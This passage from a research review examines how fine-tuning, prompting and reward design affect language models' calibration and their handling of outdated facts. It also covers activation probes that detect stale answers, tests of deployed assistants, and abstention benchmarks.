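Companies also fine-tune models for particular tasks, such as answering medical questions, and much of the training material covers facts the models already know. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that training on these familiar facts makes models overconfident.

One study asked Llama 3 8B each training question several times to find out which ones it could already answer. The study then built six training sets of equal size from school science questions, ranging from all unfamiliar to all familiar. Calibration generally got worse as the share of familiar questions rose, and even a share of one in five made it worse.

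When every training question was familiar to the model, accuracy stopped improving after about 200 training steps, but confidence kept rising. Once the model ranks the right answer first, more training can't make its answer more correct, but raising that answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.99 still lowers the training loss. When every question was unfamiliar, accuracy and confidence rose together. The model trained on unfamiliar questions was also better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.77 for the model trained on familiar questions.

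Deleting a quarter of the familiar questions improved calibration on one dataset but worsened it on another, so deletion isn't a reliable solution. Wang and colleagues' method, CogCalib, keeps these questions but treats them differently. During training, a program checks how much probability the model already gives to the correct answer. If that probability is above a threshold, the program adds a penalty for overconfidence. Otherwise, training continues as usual. The threshold changes as the model learns.

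One version of the penalty is label smoothing, which trains the model toward a probability slightly below 1. On the science questions, it reduced the ECE from 0.112 to 0.025 with no loss of accuracy. The benefit was proportionally smaller on less similar questions. On psychology questions, the same model's ECE fell from 0.234 to 0.148 with label smoothing and to 0.095 with a different penalty. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

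CogCalib treats a fact as familiar if the model already gives the same answer as the training data. If that answer is outdated, the method may keep the model from becoming extremely confident in it, but the model will still learn to treat it as correct.

### Training on new facts

Fine-tuning a model on newer facts can update its outdated knowledge, but it can also damage other knowledge. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't. They held out other known facts to test whether the model still remembered them after training.

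Accuracy on this group rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. When the researchers left out the new facts, accuracy ended at 96%, so learning new facts caused the loss, not fine-tuning itself.

New names seem to interfere with similar old ones. After the model learned that an invented city called Bergadena was in Greece, it began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the researchers replaced the invented names with random strings of characters, the model forgot almost nothing, even after learning a million new facts. Teaching a model the names of new football coaches may therefore make it forget facts about old ones, because their names look much alike.

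Self-distillation was the most successful remedy. The researchers saved a copy of the model after it had learned the question format, then penalised the model for moving too far from the copy's probabilities as it learned the new facts. Accuracy on the separate group then fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned the new facts almost as well. If the model doesn't need any new facts, training only its attention layers, which move information between words, also prevents most of the forgetting.

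This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that unfamiliar facts help calibration, because Wang and colleagues measured confidence in the answers to test questions, while Kaplan and colleagues measured how many old facts the model still got right. The accuracy figures from Kaplan and colleagues don't show whether the model also became less confident about the facts it forgot. If it didn't, updating one set of facts would make the model overconfident about others.

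In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured a model's confidence after teaching it new facts. They trained Qwen3-4B on the biographies of 200 invented authors, then tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on the invented authors from 53.5% to 83.5%. But on TruthfulQA, its accuracy fell by 13.9 percentage points and the Brier score of its stated confidence rose by 14.7 points, on a scale where 100 is worst.

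Their method, FINCH, takes smaller training steps when the model is doing badly on the new material:

step size = constant / √(recent average penalty)

Steps are half as large when the average penalty is 4 as when it is 1. With FINCH, the model learned the authors equally well and its TruthfulQA accuracy fell by only 2.6 points. But its Brier score still rose by 9.1 points.

The two Brier scores probably rose for different reasons. If an answer with confidence c changes from right to wrong, its squared error rises from (1 − c)² to c², an increase of 2c − 1, which is at most 1. The 13.9-point loss of accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning could therefore account for most of the 14.7-point rise in its Brier score. With FINCH, the 2.6-point loss of accuracy could hardly account for the 9.1-point rise, so the stated confidence itself probably became less reliable, even though the model kept most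 of its knowledge.

LoRA didn't help here, and raised the Brier score by 14.9 points. It had limited the damage in the LLaMA-7B experiment, but that experiment used general instructions rather than new facts, and measured confidence from token probabilities rather than from the model's stated confidence.

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared 12 methods of estimating confidence before and after fine-tuning, on six models and three datasets. A single extra pass through the training data could sharply change how well the methods separated good outputs from bad ones, and could also change which method worked best. A confidence threshold chosen before fine-tuning may not work afterwards, so anyone who fine-tunes a model should measure its calibration again.

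### Adding examples and reasoning to the prompt

Prompting can also change calibration. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, put up to eight solved examples in the prompt and measured the token probability of the next answer. The table shows some of their results for LLaMA-30B, now an old model.

| Task | ECE, no examples | ECE, one example | ECE, eight examples | Accuracy, none to eight |
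|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 37% to 86% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 61% to 96% |
| Commonsense questions | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 36% to 65% |
| School science questions | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 39% to 66% |

The researchers describe a general pattern in which calibration gets worse with the first few examples and then improves. The film review results fit this pattern well. But on the news topics, one example fixed most of the miscalibration, and on the commonsense questions, calibration never recovered. The model started out fairly well calibrated on the commonsense questions because it was unsure and usually wrong. Adding examples raised its accuracy, but raised its confidence more.

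Repeating an example gives worse accuracy and calibration than adding new ones. In a test on film reviews with LLaMA-7B, eight different examples gave an accuracy of 95% and an ECE of 0.06. When the researchers repeated a single example instead, accuracy was 82% or lower and ECE was at least 0.11.

For the commonsense and science questions, the prompts also asked the model to write out its reasoning before answering. Zhang and colleagues found that this made calibration much worse. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* suggests that this happens because a model can't tell from the question alone which answer its reasoning will lead to. The reasoning also inflates the answer's token probability, as in the earlier example of "the answer should be C".

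Later results are more favourable to reasoning. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), asking an untrained model to reason step by step reduced its ECE on school maths problems from 0.32 to 0.22 and raised AUROC from 0.54 to 0.62. Reasoning models were also better calibrated than ordinary chat models in the life-expectancy test by Michael and colleagues. Models have changed since 2023, and these tests didn't all measure confidence the same way, so it isn't clear which difference matters most.

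A tester with a set of marked answers can correct a model's probabilities afterwards. The usual method, temperature scaling, uses one setting to make all the probabilities more or less extreme. It worked poorly in the 2023 study. Scaling the probabilities and then averaging them within bins worked better, and reduced Llama 2 7B's average ECE on film reviews from 0.10 to 0.01. But a correction fitted to current facts will be wrong for facts that have changed, because it is based on how often the marked answers were right at each level of confidence.

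### Rewarding honest confidence

Reasoning models usually learn from a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This encourages guessing, since even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while abstaining earns nothing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proposes a different reward. The model gives both an answer and a confidence q, and the reward is 1 or 0 for the answer minus the squared error of the confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being right, then:

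expected reward = p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p, so the model scores highest by stating its honest confidence. The remaining term, p², increases with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. For a coach's name with a 45% chance of being correct, stating 0.45 scores 0.20 on average, while stating 0.95 scores −0.05.

The proof requires a penalty with an upper limit. A logarithmic penalty grows without limit as the model's confidence in a wrong answer approaches 1. Under that penalty, a model that named its best guess for the coach and honestly stated a confidence of 0.45 would earn −0.24 on average. It could earn 0 by instead naming someone who certainly isn't the coach and stating a confidence of 0.

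*Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while the new reward substantially improved it and kept accuracy high, including on types of questions that weren't in the training. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* found less benefit from a similar reward. After training on trivia and search questions, the model had an ECE of 0.157 on those questions but 0.333 on school maths problems, slightly worse than the 0.322 before training. Its AUROC on the maths problems still rose from 0.54 to 0.67, which means it got better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, even though its calibration didn't improve.

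In the same paper, training the model to match entropy-based uncertainty targets gave much better results, with an ECE of 0.03 on the maths problems. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the squared-error approach but also uses the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning.

Models can also learn to state calibrated confidence without reinforcement learning. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a version of the Brier score directly to the probabilities a model assigns to the possible confidence ratings. The average penalty is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the rating closest to its true chance of being right. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini to state confidence based on how often its repeated answers agreed. The researchers first converted agreement into observed accuracy. For example, if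 answers with 90% agreement were right only 70% of the time, the target would be 70%. This reduced overconfidence compared with using agreement as the target.

### Would the training help with stale or missing information?

These gains come mainly from questions scored against a fixed answer key, so they don't show that a model will be less confident about facts that have changed. Whether it will would depend on the date of the key. If the key is as old as the model's knowledge, a model that names the old coach with a confidence of 0.95 gets nearly the full reward, so the training reinforces its overconfidence.

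This could easily happen by accident. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* used Natural Questions, among other datasets, for training, and it is one of the benchmarks in which Jiang and colleagues found outdated answers.

Training with an answer key from 18 months after the cutoff would be more useful. Only about 45% of the coaches the model named would still be right, so the reward would be highest at a confidence of 0.45. But a model that learned to say 0.45 for every coach would be overconfident again two years later. The model would need training questions with different dates to learn that confidence should fall with time, and it would need the current date in the prompt to apply this when people use it.

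A model can consistently repeat an outdated name. Confidence targets based on agreement among its answers will then be too high, unless the examples used to set the targets include enough changed facts.

Training a model to handle missing information would require incomplete questions in the training set. If every question includes all the necessary details, training never rewards the model for noticing that one is missing. Pairs like the two versions of the question about carrying over leave would be suitable.

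### The same fact in the weights or in the prompt

Suppose a model's training data end in late 2022, when Brown coaches a club. Clark replaces him in 2024. In spring 2025, someone fine-tunes the model on the sentence "Clark coaches the club" or adds that sentence to its prompt. In autumn 2026, a user asks who coaches the club.

No published experiment seems to compare these two routes directly and then change the fact or remove the text, so the table is based on reasoning rather than experimental results. It shows what information each model would still have in each case.

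| How the model got the fact | Clark has since left, but nobody has updated the model or the prompt | The sentence is no longer in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | "Clark" in the weights, probably without a date | "Clark" in the weights, as before |
| Prompt | "Clark" in the text, with a date if the text gives one | "Brown" in the weights, from 2022 |

If Clark has left, both models will probably give the same wrong name. With an average tenure of two years, both should have about 0.45 confidence in "Clark". The prompted model can work this out if the sentence in its prompt has a date, and a person can read that sentence and check it. But the fine-tuned model may have no record of when it learned the fact. Its confidence may also be very high, because training keeps raising a sentence's probability after the model has learned it.

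Removing the sentence from the prompt affects only the prompted model. It goes back to answering "Brown", which is based on information that is now four years old and warrants a confidence of about 0.13. The new prompt contains no sign that an earlier version included a better answer. If the model learned Brown's name well, it may be as confident in "Brown" as it was in "Clark".

The fine-tuned model can also fail when the sentence was never in the prompt, because learning a fact in one wording doesn't guarantee that the model can recall it in another. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) taught a small model the capitals of invented countries in sentences such as "The capital of X is Y". The model completed sentences of that form correctly 99.5% of the time, but it never gave the right answer when the request was "- Capital of X:". A similar model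 that had first seen other facts in five different forms answered that request correctly 97.7% of the time, although it learned the new capitals from the same sentences.

A fine-tuned model might answer "Clark" to one question and "Brown" to another that means the same thing. Jang and colleagues used invented countries, for which the models had no older answer, so their experiment doesn't show how often this would happen with real facts. Their models were also very small.

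The prompted model is easier to correct than the fine-tuned one. Someone can replace "Clark" in the prompt in seconds without changing the weights, but the fine-tuned model has to be trained again, which could damage its memory of other coaches.

Researchers could run the missing comparison between fine-tuning and prompting with a few hundred invented clubs. They would first fine-tune a model on one coach for each club, then give one copy a newer coach for each club through further fine-tuning and give another copy the same names in its prompt. Asking each question in several wordings would show whether the fine-tuned model had lost the new name or just couldn't recall it from a particular wording. The most important measurement would be how much each model's confidence falls when its newer information is outdated or missing.

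## Detecting outdated knowledge in the model's weights

A model's uncertainty is a poor indicator of whether a fact has changed since training. In small models, a classifier that uses the model's internal activations identifies outdated facts much better. The classifier must rely on something correlated with change, because a frozen model has no information about later events.

### How uncertain models are about changed facts

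Elbadry and colleagues tested whether existing methods could pick out changed facts in six open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They used only questions about years after each model's cutoff. Eight measures based on the model's output, including token probability and semantic entropy, had average AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. Three methods that look for uncertainty or falsehood in the activations did little better, at 0.53 to 0.57.

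The table compares one output measure, token entropy, with a classifier that the researchers trained on changed facts. Token entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. The last two columns cover stale recalls in the paper's narrow sense, where the model names someone who left the post before the cutoff.

| Model | Cutoff | AUROC of token entropy | AUROC of trained classifier (95% interval) | Stale recalls | Missed by an entropy threshold |
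|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Sept 2022 | 0.52 | 0.95 (0.93–0.97) | 190 | 60% |
| Mistral-7B | Sept 2023 | 0.50 | 0.93 (0.90–0.96) | 58 | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dec 2023 | 0.57 | 0.93 (0.90–0.96) | 76 | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | June 2024 | 0.47 | 0.85 (0.78–0.92) | 18 | 72% |
| Gemma-2-9B | June 2024 | 0.55 | 0.83 (0.74–0.89) | 71 | 53% |
| Gemma-2-2B | June 2024 | 0.57 | 0.84 (0.78–0.91) | 41 | 68% |

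The paper's own figures don't fully support its conclusion that any method based on uncertainty or correctness is "by construction" unable to detect changed facts. Mean entropy was 1.12 for correct answers about unchanged facts, 1.99 for stale recalls and 2.93 for confabulations, so the models were on average less confident in their stale answers than in their correct ones.

The threshold results also show that entropy gives some information about whether a recall is stale. The researchers set the entropy threshold at the 80th percentile, and on average 55% of stale recalls fell below it, so the check missed them. That is poor for a safety check, but an uninformative measure would have missed about 80%. Similarly, 31% of stale recalls were more confident than the median correct answer, compared with 50% for an uninformative measure. These figures imply an AUROC of roughly 0.6 for telling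 stale recalls from correct answers.

Entropy probably does worse on changed facts as a whole because these models get so few of the unchanged ones right. Llama-2, for example, got far more of them wrong than right. If a model's answers about both kinds of fact are mostly guesses, its uncertainty will be high for both, so it won't separate them. A larger model that gets most of the unchanged facts right could give a different result.

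The averages leave out perhaps the most important case, the obsolete-current answers that name whoever held the post at the cutoff. A model may well be more confident about that person than about someone who left earlier, so entropy could be even less useful for these answers.

The researchers also measured how much each layer adds to the score of the chosen token. The pattern across layers was very similar for stale recalls and confabulations, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.997. They say this is why output confidence can't be used to tell the two apart. But the difference in mean entropy, 1.99 compared with 2.93, suggests that it can, at least to some extent.

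### Training a probe on changed facts

The classifier in the table is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that gives each activation a weight and adds up the results:

score = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the few thousand activations at one layer, recorded at the first meaningful token of the model's answer. The function σ turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The researchers labelled each question "changed" or "unchanged" and trained the probe on 80% of the facts, adjusting the weights w₁, w₂ and so on and the constant b until the scores matched the labels as closely as possible. They tested the probe on the rest.

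They trained a separate probe at every layer and reported the best one, which can exaggerate a result. Here it made little difference, because the five best layers in each model scored within 0.007 of each other.

The training labels seem to matter more than the type of classifier. A small neural network trained to recognise false statements had an average AUROC of 0.53 on changed facts. The same network trained on changed facts reached 0.82, compared with 0.89 for the linear probe. So even a tester with access to the activations is unlikely to find outdated answers with an ordinary error detector.

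Another probe distinguished stale recalls from confabulations, with AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.995. This could help a user decide whether to look for a successor. But the estimate for Qwen is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.76 to 0.98, because it is based on only 18 stale recalls.

### Is the signal separate from uncertainty?

Elbadry and colleagues trained two more probes, one for correct answers and one for uncertainty, and used five tests to see whether the probe for changed facts duplicated either of them.

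- They measured the angles between the probes' weights. The cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was at most 0.14 in size.
- They compared the probes' scores. The correlation between change and uncertainty was at most 0.20 in size, and between change and correctness at most 0.12.
- They removed the correctness and uncertainty directions from the activations and retrained the probe for changed facts. Its AUROC moved by no more than 0.001.
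- They removed ten directions for correctness, or ten for uncertainty, and retrained again. The AUROC moved by less than 0.013.
- They found each direction without training a probe, by subtracting the average activations of one group from those of another. This time the direction for changed facts overlapped with the one for uncertainty, with cosines from 0.09 to 0.60.

The first four results are good evidence that the probe isn't just another measure of uncertainty. The fifth is less clear. The researchers argue that differences between averages mix several features, such as how familiar the model is with a club, and that trained probes separate them. That is reasonable, but it means the independence holds for the trained probes and not for every way of finding the directions.

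The independence from correctness may also depend on how little the models knew. If a model gets almost every unchanged fact right, nearly all its wrong answers will be about changed facts, and a detector of wrong answers will also detect changed facts. The two targets differed in this study because the models also got most of the unchanged facts wrong. The researchers say the result may not hold for the largest models.

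### What the probe might be detecting

The activations could contain several clues that a fact is likely to have changed, and the study tests for some of them.

| Possible clue | Relevant control | Does it settle the matter? |
|---|---|---|
| The probe remembers particular facts from its training | No fact appears in both training and test sets | Yes |
| The model has named a past holder | Comparison with past holders named for unchanged facts | Mostly |
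| The question's year is past the cutoff | Only later years in the test | Partly |
| This kind of post changes hands often | None | No |

The probe convincingly separates stale recalls, where the fact had changed, from answers that name a past holder for an unchanged fact. For Llama-2, the probe's average score before conversion to a 0-to-1 scale was +4.1 for stale recalls and −5.7 for past holders of unchanged facts. The other five models showed the same pattern with smaller gaps.

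The control for years removes the easiest shortcut, because all the test questions concern years that come after the cutoff. But more facts will have changed by the later years. If coaches last two years on average and leave at a constant rate, then for a model with a September 2022 cutoff, about 31% of clubs will have changed coach by the middle of 2023 and about 83% by April 2026. With equal numbers of questions about each year from 2023 to 2026, a detector that used only the year would still have an AUROC of about 0.73.

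If half the questions were about coaches and half about company owners, who keep their companies for ten years on average, a detector that used only the year and the kind of post would score about 0.80. For a model with a June 2024 cutoff and questions about only 2025 and 2026, it would score about 0.75. The actual probes scored higher, at 0.95 for Llama-2 and 0.83 to 0.85 for the three models with the later cutoff. Still, the year and the kind of post could account for much of the probes' success, and none of the paper's baselines uses them.

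Activations may well contain both clues. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that verb tenses in the base models they tested implied a year close to the end of the training data, so a model may have a reference point for judging whether a year is late. Fierro and colleagues trained linear probes on older 7-billion-parameter models to tell relations that change, such as someone's employer, from ones that don't. The probes were right 74% to 88% of the time on kinds of relation they hadn't seen in training, when both changing and unchanging relations could have several answers. A classifier that saw only the wording of the questions was right 60% of the time. How common a fact was didn't explain the result. However, all four kinds of fact in the newer study can change, so its probe would need to pick up finer differences.

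Another possible clue is competition between people who have held the post. Elbadry and colleagues found a direction that separates stale recalls from correct answers about heads of government. When they pushed the activations a long way along it, the stale name became less likely and the current holder's name more likely or about as likely as before. But the push had similar effects on correct answers and confabulations, so the researchers conclude that the direction reflects competition among possible holders "rather than staleness specifically". They found this direction by subtracting averages, not by taking it from the probe, so the result doesn't show what the probe detects.

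This direction seems to have little effect on the models' answers. Removing it changed none of 300 answers from Llama-2 and about 9% of those from Mistral. A model may therefore contain a sign that its answer is risky without that sign affecting the answer.

### Comparing models with different cutoffs

The main evidence that the probe detects something about the model, not just the question, comes from comparing models with different cutoffs. The researchers took facts that changed after one model's cutoff but before another's, asked both models the same questions, and scored each model with its own probe. On 618 questions given to Llama-2 and Mistral, the older model had the higher probe score 99.8% of the time. Across 12 pairs of models, this figure was never below 97.5%.

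This does not rule out the question's year as an explanation, although the paper says it rules out every explanation based on the question because both models received the same text. Each model has its own probe, trained on labels based on that model's cutoff. If both probes responded only to the year, Llama-2's would have learned that many facts have changed by 2024. Qwen's would have learned to give 2025 questions lower scores than 2026 questions, so it would score 2024 questions lower still. The two probes would then disagree about a 2024 question without detecting anything about the fact.

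The comparison of Llama-2 with Qwen used 985 questions, but a fifth of the facts corresponds to only about 700. Unless the researchers split the data differently for this experiment, some of those 985 questions must concern facts that a probe had seen in training. The labels also assume a single cutoff for each model, while Pęzik and colleagues found that many models have several.

A stronger test would keep the year and the type of position the same. For example, it could use only questions about who coached a club in 2025 and check whether the probe scores clubs that have changed coach higher than clubs that haven't. If the probe does, the signal would have to come from something the model could have learned before its cutoff, such as how long the coach had been in the job or how often the club replaces its coaches.

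A probe that detected only the risk that a fact has changed would still be useful, because the appropriate confidence depends on that risk and a model's stated or measured confidence hardly reflects it. But the probe's score for a question stays the same as time passes. A tester would therefore have to check regularly how often facts with each score have changed, and use those rates to convert scores into probabilities.

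### Confidence about events after the cutoff

Models sometimes identify a question as being about the future because it asks for a prediction. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. Some questions asked whether a certain result would appear by a given date, and others asked which of four technical approaches would succeed. Four of the models had cutoffs late enough that their accuracy could be compared on advances from before and after the cutoff.

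| Model | Cutoff | Yes/no: before | Yes/no: after | Four options: before | Four options: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Aug 2025 | 50.3% | 49.1% | 83.0% | 79.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Jan 2025 | 49.5% | 52.6% | 76.2% | 69.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | July 2024 | 48.8% | 48.0% | 61.9% | 58.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | June 2024 | 47.6% | 52.6% | 49.7% | 46.6% |

On the yes/no questions, all six models were overconfident about later events, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.16 and 0.31. Since they were right about half the time, their average confidence must have been roughly 65% to 80%. On the four-option questions, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were very well calibrated, with ECEs of 0.033 and 0.022, while the other four models had ECEs of 0.2 or above.

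The main results don't include matching ECEs for events before the cutoff, so they can't show that calibration got worse after it. Accuracy on the yes/no questions was close to chance both before and after the cutoff, which suggests that the cutoff wasn't the main cause of the overconfidence. The results for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 show that a model can be well calibrated about events that weren't in its training data. It probably helps that each question is openly a prediction and lists the possible answers, unlike a question such as "Who coaches the club?"

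All six models also predicted that advances would come later than they did, by a median of four months to just over two years. A model that expects slow change will be too confident in its old knowledge. But part of this error comes from how the researchers chose the events. They included only advances that had happened by March 2026, while a sensible forecaster would also have allowed for the advances taking longer.

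### When new things look false

Outdated knowledge can also make a model reject something true. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tests language models on checking references from scientific papers and flagging those that don't match a real publication. Conferences have started to use automated reference checkers because some authors submit papers with references that a language model made up. A false alarm amounts to wrongly accusing an author of citing a publication that doesn't exist.

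GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of the real papers among references from 2021 to 2023, and 75.9% of 300 real papers from 2024 and 2025. Eight of the 12 models tested had false alarm rates between 59.5% and 88.7% on the newer papers. They seem to have treated unfamiliar papers as nonexistent.

Two models with late cutoffs did much better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 12.0% of the newer papers and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 7.3%, each within a percentage point of its rate on older papers. They may have been better at allowing for papers they hadn't seen, or they may have seen these papers in training. Kim and colleagues tested whether the models could name a paper's authors from its title, and found what they call a preliminary signal that Opus 4.7 did better because of judgement rather than memory.

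The commercial services also changed during the study. When the researchers repeated the test on older papers four months later, the false alarm rate had risen from 12.7% to 16.1% for Sonnet and from 7.2% to 15.4% for Opus. Both increases are larger than the difference between old and new papers, so anyone who measures a hosted model should compare results from the same period.

Reminding the models of their training cutoff reduced the false alarms, mostly because the models abstained more often. Abstaining is the right response for a paper that appeared after the cutoff, although a person then has to check the reference. Ideally a model would abstain only on papers it couldn't have seen, but the researchers leave that to future work.

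### Practical ways to find outdated answers

Few users have the access they would need to train a probe. The table lists three alternatives that work with any model.

| Method | Cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Sort questions by how fast their answers change | One run of a small classifier per question | Can't tell which changeable facts have changed |
| Compare models with different cutoffs | At least one extra answer per question | Changes after the newest cutoff |
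| Look the fact up | A search and more text to process, or a person's time | Missing, late or outdated sources |

The detection method that takes the least computation is sorting questions by whether their answers can change. Pletenev and colleagues trained a small classifier to do this on 3,487 questions, most of them from real users of an AI assistant. Averaged over seven languages, it scored 0.91, compared with 0.81 for GPT-4.1 on the same metric. The classifier uses only the question, so it works before the model has answered and doesn't depend on the model's cutoff.

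But knowing that an answer can change doesn't show whether the model got it right. Pletenev and colleagues used the classifier's output to predict which of Llama 3.1 8B's answers were correct on six standard question sets. The output alone had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than chance. Combining it with a measure of the model's uncertainty gave mixed results. For instance, adding it to mean token entropy raised AUROC from 0.56 to 0.70 on one set but left it at 0.59 on another.

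Most of a small model's errors come from missing knowledge rather than outdated knowledge, and some of the reference answers in these sets are themselves out of date, so this isn't a fair test of how well the method finds outdated answers. The classifier is better suited to deciding which questions need a search. It outputs only yes or no, so it can't show how soon an answer will need checking again.

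Comparing models with different training cutoffs can show which of an older model's answers are outdated. Suppose a model with a 2022 cutoff names Brown as a club's coach and one with a 2024 cutoff names Clark. If both are otherwise accurate about the club, the coach has probably changed. But anyone with access to the newer model could simply use its answer. The comparison also doesn't show whether Clark has since left, and if both models name Brown, both may be out of date.

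Disagreement can also mean that one of the models is guessing. For more than three-quarters of Elbadry's questions, Qwen2.5-7B gave a wrong answer about a fact that hadn't changed, so if it disagreed with an older model, the most likely reason would be that it didn't know the answer. The method needs models that know the subject well, and ideally a check that each model gives the same name every time it is asked the same question.

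Of the three, only looking the fact up can reveal a recent change, but it can also introduce errors. When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 make up to five database searches for each reference, the share of invented references it caught rose from 84% to 97%, but its false alarm rate also rose, from 41% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's false alarm rate was about 3.4 times as high with access to a reference-checking program as without tools.

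The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned nothing. But individual databases often lack real papers, and recent papers may not be in any of them yet. A better rule is to flag a reference only if several sources lack it or if its details contradict a record. In one version, a program checked each reference against databases by fixed rules and passed only unclear cases to Claude Sonnet 4.6. This version caught 99% of the invented references, with a false alarm rate of 3.7%. The researchers treat this result as an upper limit because they developed the program alongside the test.

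The same caution applies to facts about people and prices. A search that finds no mention of a new coach is weak evidence that the old one is still there, especially at a small club. An undated page that names the old coach is also weak evidence. Checking against a stored list of answers is fast and takes little compute, but the list needs regular updates. Jiang and colleagues found that many published lists are out of date.

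These methods work best together. A classifier can pick out questions whose answers may change, and the system can then run a search only for those. If the search finds nothing recent, the model should give its answer with a date and lower its confidence.

### Outdated answers from deployed assistants

Many assistants now search the web, so results for small models without a search tool don't show how often users get outdated answers. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. The German broadcaster DW, which took part, reports that 20% of the answers contained major factual errors. One answer still named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had replaced him. The 20% also includes invented details, so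 at most 20% of the answers had a major error caused by outdated information.

A newer test counts changed facts separately, but it is much weaker evidence. Search Engine World's *AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones*, an article for online marketers, describes a July 2026 test of 15 assistants on 50 questions in German and English. The answers to 44 of the questions had recently changed. The article reports that 242 of the 1,500 responses, or 16%, were outdated or wrong. None of these errors were on the other six questions, so the error rate on changed facts was 242 out of 1,320, or about 18%.

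Of each assistant's 100 answers, the number that were outdated or wrong was 0 for Claude, 8 for ChatGPT, 16 for Gemini and 52 for Microsoft's Copilot. The article attributes the good results to searching the web for every question, but also reports that Copilot visibly ran searches.

The article gives totals and selected quotations but not the full set of answers, so readers can't check the scoring. It also counts outdated answers together with otherwise wrong ones. For example, Perplexity's figure for the German tax allowance didn't match the amount for 2026 or 2025. Six unchanged facts are far too few to support the article's claim that assistants don't invent changes, even if all 15 assistants got them right in both languages.

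Some of the quoted answers also included misleading dates. Mistral's assistant said that Germany's monthly transport pass "costs €49 per month in 2026", but the pass cost €49 in 2024 and now costs €63. A date in an answer helps only if it is the date of the information. Adding today's date to an old price makes the error harder to notice than giving no date.

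## Detecting missing or outdated material in the prompt

Models can in principle detect that their prompt lacks something, but they miss many such gaps. A short instruction to stay within the supplied material helps a lot in some tests, but similar instructions make models more likely to rely on an outdated document.

### How often models notice a gap

AbstentionBench, the source of the dog-medicine question, tests this ability broadly. Kirichenko and colleagues combined 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, and used them to test 20 models. The most relevant of the benchmark's six categories are "stale" questions, about things that changed after training, and questions with an underspecified context. The researchers made some of the underspecified questions by deleting everything before the final question in maths and science problems.

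The main score is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. The score ranged from nearly 100% on questions nobody can answer to nearly zero on a set of medical questions, depending on the dataset and model. Model size made almost no difference on average. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters did about as well as the version with 8 billion.

Accuracy didn't reliably predict abstention either. The more accurate models abstained more often on maths problems with missing details but less often on stale questions. One plausible reason is that a model with more knowledge has more old answers to give.

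These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and some newer ones, such as GPT-5.6-terra in the painkiller study, do better. But progress hasn't been steady, and some kinds of training seem to make models less likely to abstain.

### How training affects abstention

Kirichenko's team compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from, to isolate the effect of reasoning training. Abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models, and it was also lower on maths and science questions, which reasoning training concentrates on. When the researchers let one of these models, s1.1, reason for longer, its accuracy rose but its abstention either stayed the same or got worse. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results, and two pairs of models are too few to show that all reasoning training has this effect.

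The models expressed more doubt in their reasoning than in their final answers, as in the earlier example of the ladder with no length. A program could look for such doubt and warn the user. But when the researchers scored the reasoning as well, they also counted more abstentions on questions that did have an answer. Developers trained s1.1 to write "Wait" and question its own work, so it can express doubt even when nothing is missing.

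Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a series of open models whose developer publishes a version from each stage of training. Training on example replies and then on preferences made the model better at abstaining in most categories, but the first of these stages sharply reduced abstention on questions with missing context. The researchers suspect the training examples included few such questions. A final stage, which rewarded answers a computer could verify, reduced abstention overall.

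A penalty for wrong answers could counter this. Suppose a model earns 1 for a correct answer, loses k for a wrong one and gets 0 for abstaining. If its answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward for answering is:

p − k(1 − p)

This is positive only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). With k = 4, for example, the model should answer only when p is above 0.8. The training would also need the paired complete and incomplete questions described earlier.

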